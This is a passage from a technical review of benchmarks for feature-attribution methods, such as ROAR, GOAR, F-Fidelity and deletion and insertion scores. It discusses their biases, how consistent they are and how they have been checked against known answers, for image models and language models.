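2. Add a little noise, then use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to bring the result closer to a natural image.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and count those it misclassifies.
4. Repeat at greater strengths, and keep counting an image as misclassified even if a later network gets it right.

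The last rule is needed because subtracting too much can make the classes distinguishable again. Without the diffusion model, the retrained network could recognise the pattern that the experimenter subtracted, and every attribution method scored worse than a random pattern.

Park and colleagues tested GOAR on artificial data with 64 features, each averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They added increasing amounts of noise to a correct attribution. GOAR gave worse scores to noisier attributions, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same results for all of them. The data are hard for a removal test because any single feature, with a variance of 0.3, is enough for about 97% accuracy. But all 64 features are equally informative, so a test of rankings should give every order of removal the same score. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual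 pixels.

GOAR separated the attribution methods more clearly than ROAR or ROAD did on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Gradients and SmoothGrad did best, although both had done worse than random removal in the 2019 study. GOAR uses the sign and size of every score, so this reversal doesn't show which test ranked pixels more accurately.

Park and colleagues used three tabular datasets to compare attributions with the known features of an interpretable model, such as logistic regression. On two of them, Adult and HELOC, GOAR's scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.95 with the overlap between the top-ranked features and the correct ones, while ROAR's correlated at −0.75 and −0.63. However, if the correct answer for a logistic regression is its list of weights, the gradient matches it by construction. GOAR also judges an attribution as a direction in which to move the input, so some of the agreement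 may come from this shared definition of importance.

It is also unclear whether GOAR avoids the blur bias. Park and colleagues did not test blurred maps or coarse methods such as Grad-CAM, and they warn that the diffusion model may fail to correct unnatural changes that vary slowly across an image. A smooth map could introduce such changes. Correcting all of CIFAR-10 took three to four minutes on one graphics card.

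### Rereading the 2019 ranking

The two most successful methods in the 2019 study, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, tended to remove whole objects, but the study had no control that removed solid blocks. The methods' large advantage could therefore come from finding the right pixels, removing a solid region, or both.

The rectangle results on CUB-200 give a rough idea of how much shape could matter. The next table shows the accuracy for each ranking as a percentage of the accuracy for scattered random pixels in the same study. A lower percentage means more damage relative to random removal. SG² stands for SmoothGrad-Squared.

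| Share removed | SG² on gradients, Birdsnap | SG² on Guided Backprop, Birdsnap | Random rectangle, CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 65% | 87% |
| 30% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| 50% | 65% | 32% | 40% |
| 70% | 55% | 22% | 25% |
| 90% | 33% | 14% | 9% |

At 90% removal, the random rectangle did more relative damage than either attribution ranking. Shape and central position might therefore account for the whole advantage at that level. At 10%, both attribution rankings did more damage than the rectangle, which suggests that they located something important. SmoothGrad-Squared on Guided Backprop kept its lead up to 70%, but the version on gradients had lost it by 30%.

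This comparison is only approximate. Birdsnap has 500 classes instead of 200, and its networks started from random weights. Mask leakage may also have hidden part of the attribution rankings' advantage, because their masks can reveal information about the class and a random rectangle can't.

There is no comparable rectangle test for the other two datasets in the 2019 study. At 10% removal, SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients was only 3.3 points better than random pixels on ImageNet and 1.4 points better on Food-101. Its very large leads appeared at higher removal percentages, where the shape of the mask probably matters more.

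Shape could also explain the keep-and-retrain results, because solid patches summarise an image poorly. On ImageNet, networks trained on the top tenth of pixels according to SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad on Guided Backprop reached accuracies of 62.42% and 62.09%, slightly below the 63.60% reached with a random tenth. Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, recommend using both tests because ROAR removes the top-ranked locations "in one large grouping" and can miss errors in their order. Blurring can scramble that order with little effect on the ROAR score, as long as the mask still covers the object.

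### Smooth maps can also be more accurate

A preference for solid regions may be justified, because objects occupy connected regions and convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels. If a network relies on a bird's head, a faithful map should mark most of the head. A map that marks isolated pixels may be a noisy estimate of that faithful map, in which case blurring could make it more accurate.

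The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because how much information a map contains is different from how well it ranks pixels. Multiplying a perfect map by −1 preserves all its information but produces the worst possible order. Squaring the scores discards their signs, yet it improved all three base methods in the 2019 study, and few people would call that improvement false. The inequality shows only that a better score doesn't prove a map contains more information about the model.

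Some evidence for smoothing comes from outside retraining tests. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) places images of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the attribution falls in the correct cell. Smoothed maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input located the correct cell better than SmoothGrad did, except for gradient times input on ResNet18. The test removes no pixels, so a solid mask can't score better by hiding more of the image. But the score depends only on the cell, so it is weak evidence of how precisely a map marks the features inside it.

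Fong and Vedaldi made their simplified masks by blurring the learned masks into solid regions, and the simplified masks worked with all three fills. This is evidence from the original network that solid regions score well. In a related result, *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) adds a penalty for total variation when learning masks that preserve a prediction. The penalty made it harder to find a mask that gave a high probability to the second most likely class, so smoother masks were less able to support a wrong answer.

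The same paper's deletion scores suggest that solid regions may not have the advantage on the original network that they have under ROAR. SmoothGrad scored 0.08 and gradient times input scored 0.10, both better than the learned mask with the smoothness penalty. That mask scored 0.13, the same as a random mask. Removing scattered pixels can disturb a network that has never trained on such images, even if little information is lost.

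### Controls with the same shape

An experimenter can separate location from shape by adding a control that removes the same amount of each image in a similarly solid region, placed without looking at the model. If $A_{\text{pixels}}$, $A_{\text{blocks}}$ and $A_{\text{method}}$ are the accuracies after retraining, then

$$A_{\text{pixels}} - A_{\text{method}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{pixels}} - A_{\text{blocks}})}_{\text{shape}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{blocks}} - A_{\text{method}})}_{\text{location}}$$

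If a method gains only from removing solid regions, the second term will be near zero. If the network relies on particular connected regions and the method finds them, removing them should do more damage than removing blocks of the same shape elsewhere. The blocks should match the method's masks in area and total variation, and the experimenter should remove a small enough share of the image that the blocks can miss the object.

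A rectangle is only a rough match for most attribution masks. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) uses a closer match, maps that the same method produced for other images, which have similar values and a similar amount of fine detail. The experimenter increases the perturbation until the classifier changes its prediction, once using the correct map and once using a borrowed one, and compares the amounts required.

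The same control could work with retraining. If most photographs have their subject in the centre, a map borrowed from another image will often hide the subject too, so the comparison also controls for position. However, an image's own map may leak information about its class, which a map borrowed at random from the whole dataset does not contain. Borrowing only from images of the same class would preserve any leakage that depends on the class alone, making it fairer to compare how well the method locates evidence in each image.

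## Adapting the model to missing inputs

An experimenter can train the network on inputs with missing pixels before the test, instead of looking for a better way to fill them in. ROAR does this by training a new network for every set of masks, but this lets class information leak through the masks and means that the network tested is not the one that was explained. To reduce both problems, later methods train on random masks or retrain only a small part of the network.

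### Outputs that the training data never settled

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find the usual complaint about unfamiliar inputs too weak. They argue that when a single trained model's confidence falls after someone replaces part of its input, the replacement clearly caused the fall. Asking how the model would have responded if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

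Their own objection is that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends on incidental details of training, such as the random starting weights and the designer's settings, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. The experimenter removes a word by replacing it with the mask symbol. This symbol never occurred in the sentiment data, yet every importance score depends on the model's output for it. Suppose two training runs both call "superb" positive with 95% probability, but one gives the mask symbol 50% and the other gives it 90%. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

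### Training on masked copies

Hase and colleagues propose a remedy, Counterfactual Training, which adds a masked copy of every text to each training batch. The copy keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random, but has the same label even when the words that decided it are missing. Over many such copies, a model does best by giving each class the probability that the visible words justify, so it learns what to predict when evidence is missing. This resembles the average over plausible values that Covert and colleagues recommended, but doesn't need a generative model to supply the values.

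EVAL-X also trains on random masks, but it trains a separate network for the evaluation. Hase and colleagues train the model that people will use, so the attribution and the score describe the same model. However, the developer has to choose this approach before training, and each batch doubles in size. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, with the largest loss, 1.46 points, on a set of clinical-trial articles.

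Training on masked copies made BERT much less sensitive to gaps. Hase and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and compared five methods of removing them. With ordinary training, replacing tokens with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol did. Averaging over plausible words from a language model, the counterpart of a generative fill, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. When they trained BERT on masked copies of sentence pairs, its accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points and the differences between the methods almost disappeared.

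The training also changed the faithfulness scores. The next table shows comprehensiveness, which is how many percentage points the model's confidence falls when the chosen words are removed. A random search chooses the words by trying many sets and keeping the one with the best score.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 55.8 | 31.6 |
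| Evidence Inference | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | 35.3 | 22.2 |

On four of the five datasets, the score fell by more than a third. Hase and colleagues explain that when a model hasn't been trained on masked text, it is easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme. Fong and Vedaldi's search for image masks exploited the same weakness. The score may also have fallen because a model trained on incomplete texts learns to use whatever evidence remains and so depends less on any one passage, but the scores can't be used to separate these two causes.

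The ranking of the methods can change too. On SNLI, LIME ranked seventh of eight methods on sufficiency with ordinary models and fourth with models trained on masked copies.

Masks from a real attribution method would match the test more closely than random ones. Hase and colleagues tried this on a small scale and found that explaining every training example can multiply the number of model runs by up to 1,000. The explanations also kept changing as the model learned.

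Madsen, Reddy and Chandar proposed masked fine-tuning, which works on the same principle, for masked language models such as RoBERTa. These models learn to predict hidden words during pretraining, but ordinary fine-tuning does not show them the mask symbol. Masked fine-tuning adds it back, so the same model can be used in every round of Recursive ROAR.

### Fine-tuning a copy of the network

Many networks already exist and nobody is going to train them again for the sake of a test. *F-Fidelity* therefore adapts a copy:

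1. Copy the network and fine-tune the copy on inputs from which up to a share $\beta$ of the elements is missing at random.
2. Take the $s$ highest-ranked pixels of a test image.
3. Remove a random fraction $\alpha$ of them, but never more than the share $\beta$ of the whole image.
4. Record the loss of accuracy, averaged over several random draws.
5. Do the same with the pixels outside the top $s$.

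For an image of $n$ pixels, the number removed in step 3 is

$$\min(\alpha s,\; \beta n)$$

With 1,024 pixels, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the test removes 50 of the top 100 pixels. It removes 102 of the top 500 because it reaches the cap before removing 250.

One fine-tuned copy can be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR requires training new networks for each ranking and each share of pixels. The copy can't learn to predict the class from which pixels are missing, since it is fine-tuned only on random masks. The cap keeps the number of missing pixels within the range used in fine-tuning, but their arrangement still differs. Random masks spread over the whole image, while the test removes pixels from the regions that the map ranks highly, so the altered images may still differ somewhat from those used in fine-tuning.

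Removing only some of the top pixels should also reduce the advantage of solid maps, because the removed pixels still have intact neighbours inside the region. Blurring the maps, as Song and colleagues did for ROAR and ROAD, could test this.

The copy is closer to the explained network than a network trained from scratch would be, but it can still learn to rely on different pixels. In the earlier example of two identical pixels, the original network used only the first. Fine-tuning hides that pixel in some images, which teaches the copy to use the second. Removing the first pixel then doesn't hurt the copy's performance, although the original depended on it. A model trained by the method of Hase and colleagues also learns to use the second pixel, but in that case the attribution map explains the same model that is being tested.

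*F-Fidelity* tests the score against a known answer by mixing noise into one method's maps in steps of 20%, from none to pure noise. A sound test should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. The paper measures agreement with this order by rank correlation. The table shows the results for removing the top-ranked pixels, with signs reversed so that 1 is a perfect match. Plain fidelity uses the original network, and R-Fidelity removes a random part of the top pixels without fine-tuning or a cap.

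| Images and maps | Plain fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost the reverse of the correct order, with pure noise near the top. The paper attributes this to leakage through the masks and possibly to problems in retraining. Smoothness can't explain the ranking, because noise breaks up Grad-CAM's solid patches, which should have worsened the maps' ROAR score.

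R-Fidelity is already perfect in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement comes from removing fewer pixels at random. Fine-tuning and the cap helped with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 and with a set of sensor records of mechanical faults. On the sensor records, the match for keeping the top-ranked inputs rose from 0.53 to 0.86. In image tests that kept the top-ranked pixels, all four scores gave the correct order.

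Plain fidelity was also nearly perfect on two text datasets with LSTM classifiers. *F-Fidelity* concludes that text models often tolerate missing words, and it advises measuring a model's accuracy under random masking before choosing a test. These results can be consistent with the large changes that Hase and colleagues found with BERT, because a score can change a lot and still rank six increasingly noisy versions of one map correctly.

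Ranking maps by noise is an easy test. A score that measured only smoothness would probably pass it too, because noise makes a map rougher. The test also doesn't show whether a score compares two different methods fairly.

The paper also uses the cap to estimate how many pixels matter. Suppose 300 of the 1,024 pixels are equally important, the rest matter much less, and a perfect map ranks the 300 first. With the same settings as before, the loss of accuracy grows until $s$ reaches about 204, where the cap takes effect. The loss stays level until $s$ reaches 300, then falls because the 102 removed pixels increasingly include unimportant ones. The value of $s$ at which the loss starts to fall is the estimated number of important pixels. The estimate depends on the ranking being correct, so it can't also be evidence for the ranking.

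### Negative scores that survive removal

ROAR rated well-founded methods below a random order, and Cai and colleagues attribute much of this to the sign of the scores. In MNIST, for example, the downstroke of a 7 is also evidence for a 1, so its pixels can get negative scores in an image of a 7. Removing the highest-scored pixels first leaves them in place. In an image of a 1, the same stroke supports the correct class, so it is removed. The stroke is then common among the 7s and rare among the 1s, and a retrained network can learn to associate it with 7.

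This resembles the leakage through masks, since what remains in the image again depends on the class the map explained. It also helps explain why Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores improved the base methods.

Cai and colleagues tried to prove that such a shared feature always becomes more informative about the class in which it survives. Their proof replaces two differences with first-order approximations, which are accurate only if removal affects a small share of the images. Otherwise the claim can fail. For example, with three equally common classes, a feature might appear in every image of the second class, 5% of the first and none of the third. The feature then carries 0.17 bits of information about whether an image belongs to the first class, mostly because images with the feature usually belong to the second. After removal deletes the feature from the second class,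 it carries only 0.03 bits.

They also show that a feature can raise a class's score and still lower its probability. If two classes start with equal scores, and a feature adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second, the softmax probability of the first falls from 50% to 27%. Maps computed for probabilities can therefore give negative attributions to parts of the correct object. This doesn't account for the 2019 results, because Hooker and colleagues computed their maps for the score before the softmax.

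Ranking by magnitude solves the sign problem but not the redundant-pixel problem, so Cai and colleagues prefer keep-and-retrain. They think Hooker and colleagues dismissed this method unfairly, because the wide spread of ROAR scores came partly from mixing signed maps with squared ones.

### Retraining only the last layer

Cai and colleagues start from the network being explained instead of random weights, to save computation and stay closer to that network. In the version that needs the least computation, they freeze everything except the classification head, the last layer, which turns internal features into class scores. They then fine-tune the head on images that keep only the top-ranked pixels. In a companion test, they remove pixels by the magnitude of their attribution scores and fine-tune the head on what is left.

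According to the paper, the version that keeps pixels is 100 times faster than keep-and-retrain when it uses 10% of the training images and 10% of the training rounds. That figure comes from multiplying the two tenfold reductions, and it varies with how long the original training took. With the settings in the paper's small experiments, the same calculation gives speedups of about 30 times for MNIST, 80 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The experimenter also needs attribution maps for only a tenth of the training images.

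On CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracies were:

| Ranking | Remove and retrain (lower is better) | Keep and retrain (higher is better) | Keep, fine-tune the head (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.34 | 63.34 | 19.12 |
| Gradient | 74.05 | 72.58 | 19.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.16 | 83.45 | 23.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 79.54 | 83.86 | 31.57 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first in both tests that keep pixels, here and on MNIST and STL-10. Cai and colleagues take this as support for the tests, because they expected that order from theory. The argument is circular if the tests are used to find out which method is best. Integrated Gradients also has a built-in advantage whenever its reference value is also used as the fill, as the linear examples showed.

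Fine-tuning only the head leaves much of the accuracy loss caused by unfamiliar images. With a random 90% of the pixels missing from ImageNet photographs, Cai and colleagues' ResNet50 with a fine-tuned head reached 12.98% accuracy. In Hooker and colleagues' study, accuracy was 0.5% without adaptation and 63.53% after full retraining. The studies differ in their details, but the comparison suggests that adapting the head recovers only about a fifth of the accuracy that full retraining does. Freezing the rest of the network preserves the behaviour being explained, including its poor performance on images with missing pixels.

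The two head-only tests can also disagree. These are the ImageNet accuracies with half the pixels removed, for ResNet50 and for SwinT, a vision transformer:

| Ranking | ResNet50, top kept | ResNet50, top removed | SwinT, top kept | SwinT, top removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.11 | 38.11 | 45.39 | 45.39 |
| Gradient | 32.43 | 27.70 | 43.26 | 49.23 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.85 | 18.51 | 42.01 | 24.14 |
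| Integrated Gradients | 50.13 | 20.94 | 52.03 | 47.98 |

SmoothGrad does worse than random when its top pixels are kept, but better than Integrated Gradients when they are removed. The first test uses signed scores and the second uses magnitudes, so SmoothGrad may identify the right pixels but get the sign of their effect wrong.

On SwinT, Integrated Gradients did worse than random in the removal test. Cai and colleagues suspect the cause is the straight path it follows from the reference image. For $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2$ at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), the two inputs stay equal along the path, so the gradient is zero and both inputs score zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise along the path fixed the problem, raising accuracy with the top-ranked half kept from 52.03% to 68.54%. The diagnosis is reasonable, but Cai and colleagues attribute the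 bad result to a fault in the method, after good results elsewhere had been used to support the tests.

### Leaving patches out

An experimenter can delete some of an image's patches from a vision transformer's input sequence and run the network on the rest, without filling in the removed pixels. A convolutional network can't do the same, because its filters need a value at every position. Jain, Salman and colleagues examine patch deletion in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022).

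Dropping patches requires no training and tests the same network that the attributions explain. But it can only remove whole patches, so it can't check how the attributions rank the pixels within a patch.

An input with parts removed and not filled in may still be unfamiliar to the model. In text experiments by Hase and colleagues, cutting tokens out of the sequence lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them from the attention layers did. Cutting tokens out shifts the remaining ones to new positions, whereas hiding them does not. The patches that remain in an image should therefore keep the position codes they had in the full image.

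### Language models with billions of parameters

The evidence that training on masked inputs works comes mainly from small models. Hase and colleagues used BERT-Base, which has about 110 million parameters, and RoBERTa-Base. The main experiments in *F-Fidelity* used ResNets and LSTMs.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) covers Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which write text one token at a time. Huang and Chan leave the models unchanged and correct how much text the test removes.

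They start from an existing pair of scores that use each token's importance, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping it. A token that isn't kept becomes a vector of zeros. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the model's probabilities for the next token, and $\Delta_0$ is the change when every token is zero, the sufficiency score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

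The comprehensiveness score is $\Delta/\Delta_0$ when the probabilities are reversed, so that important tokens tend to disappear.

A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more text and so looks more sufficient. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and had a sufficiency of 0.089.

Huang and Chan raise all the scores $s_i$ of a text with $m$ tokens to a power $a$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$:

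$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\,a} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04. The original test keeps 1.6 tokens on average for the first method and 1.1 for the second. Each of the second method's scores is the square of the first's, so the correction makes the two sets identical at every value of $\pi$. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ from 5% to 95% and average over 15 random draws at each one.

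When the amount of text was equal, all the methods beat random scores on average sufficiency for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Comprehensiveness separated the methods poorly. With Mistral, averages ranged from 0.490 to 0.520, and random scores reached 0.499. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods misorder the most important words.

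Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models they tested, including Llama-3.1-70B. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this lead comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Grad-ELLM ranks fourth on average over the other four datasets.

The BoolQ results also show that equal amounts of text don't make the altered inputs familiar to the model. Random attributions had a comprehensiveness of 1.888 there, so partly erasing the text changed the model's output more, on average, than erasing all of it. In another version, Huang and Chan froze the attention weights at their values for the intact text, so that the model couldn't redirect its attention around the gaps. This lowered the BoolQ figure to 0.691, but it raised the figure for random attributions with Mistral on short film reviews from 0.466 to 1.031.

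## Whether the benchmarks agree with each other and with known answers

Researchers can check a removal test much as they would check a psychological test, for reliability (whether it gives consistent results) and validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure). A score must be reliable to be valid, but reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Researchers can check reliability without knowing the correct attribution map, but to check validity they need one to compare with, and it is rarely available.

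### Consistency across images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used statistics from psychological testing. They trained a small convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and computed maps for all 10,000 test images with sensitivity analysis, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network much as LRP does. They used the Sobel edge filter as a control.

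They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, replacing them with either the dataset mean or random colours, and computed the AOPC for both removal orders. They also computed a single-pixel score, the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the change in output when only that pixel is removed. They left out ROAR because it can't score an individual map.

Each image in effect ranks the attribution methods, so Tomsett and colleagues treated the images as judges and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

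$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the images agree no more than chance would produce. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. These are the results, with 100 pixels removed for the AOPC:

| Score | Mean fill, with edge filter | Random fill, with edge filter | Mean fill, without edge filter | Random fill, without edge filter |
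|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel score | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Even the highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65. It is that high partly because the edge filter's low ranking was more consistent across images than the rankings of the attribution methods.

A low alpha doesn't mean the average ranking is wrong, however. Suppose one of two methods beats the other on a share $p$ of a large number of images. Alpha is then $(2p-1)^2$. If the method wins on 60% of the images, alpha is only 0.04, although 10,000 images would leave no real doubt that it wins more often. For alpha to reach 0.65, it would have to win on about 90%. The average can therefore be a reliable guide to which method usually scores better but little help in deciding which map to trust for a particular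 photograph. Tomsett and colleagues were concerned with individual photographs because people who base decisions on a model's output look at individual maps.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses two of these reliability checks to compare scores and repeats the warning that passing them doesn't establish validity.

### Consistency between scores

The averages in the CIFAR-10 experiment also depended on the score. With the mean fill, gradient times input ranked first when the most relevant pixels were removed first. It ranked last when the least relevant pixels were removed first. The edge filter, which does not use the network, was among the best in this second test.

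Tomsett and colleagues explain why edge-like maps do well when their lowest-scoring pixels go first but badly when their highest-scoring pixels are removed first. These maps assign low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the mean removes little information. They assign high scores to edges, and replacing all the pixels along an edge only changes its contrast, so the edge remains.

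The other reason is that gradient times input and DeepSHAP rank the pixels with the most negative scores as least relevant. These pixels are supposed to be evidence against the class, so removing them should raise the class probability. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability had almost no room to rise, and any damage from the removal lowered the score. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than random removal.

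The correlations across images also suggest that the AOPC depends partly on the image, not just on the quality of the attribution map. For each method, images with a large fall when the most relevant pixels were removed first tended to also have a large fall when the least relevant were removed first, with correlations from 0.11 for the edge filter to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. A good map should give a large fall in the first order and a small one in the second, so the correlation should be negative if both falls measured the quality of the map. We would expect positive correlations if the prediction for some images falls easily whichever pixels are removed.

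Tomsett and colleagues tested a single network and present their results as proof that scores *can* be unreliable. They advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own models and to report several scores.

More recent results on ImageNet show a similar conflict. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) scored 11 existing attribution methods by insertion and deletion on 3,000 images per network, using the same constant fill for both. The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from the paper's table, is about −0.75 on ResNet50 and −0.57 on VGG16, so methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. On both networks, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score, probably because removing its scattered pixels from a photograph disturbs the network, but those pixels alone show too little of the object.

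Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as in the Symmetric Relevance Gain of Blücher and colleagues (2024), can cancel some of the damage. Suppose that the output starts at $s_0$ and that lost evidence and damage simply add up. If $E_M(k)$ and $E_L(k)$ are the falls from lost evidence after removing the $k$ most or least relevant pixels, and $D(k)$ is the fall from damage, then the difference between the curves is

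$$\big[s_0 - E_L(k) - D(k)\big] - \big[s_0 - E_M(k) - D(k)\big] = E_M(k) - E_L(k)$$

The damage cancels only if it is the same in both orders. It won't be if the highest-ranked pixels lie along edges and the lowest-ranked ones form flat areas, as in the maps that Tomsett and colleagues describe. This may be one reason the combined score remained unstable when Picard and colleagues tested it with more fills and more than the original six methods.

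### Three criteria, three winners

Some disagreement would remain even if removal did no damage at all, because the scores define faithfulness differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third criterion called infidelity. Infidelity measures how far the attributions $\phi_j$ are from the changes in output that they are supposed to predict. In their example, the experimenter removes each of four features in turn:

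$$\mathrm{INFD} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\Big(\phi_j - \big[s(x) - s(x \text{ without } j)\big]\Big)^2$$

The model's score is 20 when all four features are present. Removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. With only two features left, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. The table compares the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features in each.

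| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one criterion. Every number in the table is exact, so more images or a better fill would not show which attribution is best overall.

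Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict here because the features interact. If the score were a weighted sum and removed features counted as zero, the score a pair keeps on its own would equal the score lost by removing it, so the same pair would be best by both criteria. In this example, removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12 points, yet features 1 and 2 by themselves score only 1. The example proves that the criteria can disagree, but it doesn't show how often they do on real models.

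Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in the explanations themselves. Highlighting features can mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness and deletion test, or that they are enough to support it, which sufficiency and insertion test. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't specify which is meant. They advise choosing the criterion that fits the explanation's use, and reporting the choice and the reasons for it.

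They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which divide joint effects among the factors involved. The short history and the high use would then get 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named one, so the notice would not tell an applicant where an error in the record would matter most.

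This advice helps in choosing between deletion and insertion, but even a suitable criterion can give a misleading score if the network doesn't process the altered images reliably. Shanklin and colleagues also leave ROAR out of their framework, which covers only tests of a fixed model.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check validity more directly by deciding in advance which features a network must use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, do this by modifying existing datasets. For example, an experimenter could label each image by coin flip and add a small mark to every image with one of the two labels. A network that does much better than chance on new images must be using the mark. Zhou and colleagues tested saliency maps, rationales and attention on their modified datasets and found several deficiencies. They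 recommend that developers test new attribution methods against known answers before anyone relies on them.

Controlling the data does not always ensure that a network uses the intended features. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes an artificial dataset in which objects in the centre and at the edge of the image were both meant to matter, but a network reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge.

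A faithful map of this network would leave out the central objects, but comparing it with the designer's list would count that omission as a mistake. ROAR could also penalise the map, because a retrained network might learn to use the central objects. *AttributionLab* therefore specifies the network as well as the data, but warns that tests run only on designed networks may be biased.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) offers more realistic images with some of the same control. It contains 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, and each complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The dataset labels exactly which pixels belong to each part. Because every species has all five parts, a bird with one part missing can't be mistaken for a complete bird of another species. An experimenter can therefore remove a meaningful part, such as a beak, instead of the patch of pixels that an ordinary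 deletion test removes. The labels record only where each part is, so finding out how much the network relied on a part still requires a removal experiment.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes the in-domain single-deletion score, a test for ImageNet models. The experimenter first trains the model to accept images with a patch missing, then deletes one patch at a time and compares the effect with the patch's attribution. Each altered image has only one gap, of a kind the model saw in training, which mostly avoids the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. The paper also uses the score to compare models, which ordinary deletion scores don't allow.

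In the benchmark's ranking of 23 attribution methods, Integrated Gradients can do better than methods related to Grad-CAM and methods based on perturbation, and the sign of the scores matters more than researchers had assumed. Both findings contrast with the ROAR results, in which Grad-CAM did far better than Integrated Gradients and squaring the scores, which removes their sign, helped. The two tests measure different things, though. Deleting an image patch while keeping the model fixed shows whether the patch raised or lowered the class score, while a retrained network can learn from a feature whether it originally raised or lowered that score. In the patch-deletion benchmark, models designed to be explainable scored much higher than standard ones, but the design choices that raised the score tended to reduce accuracy.

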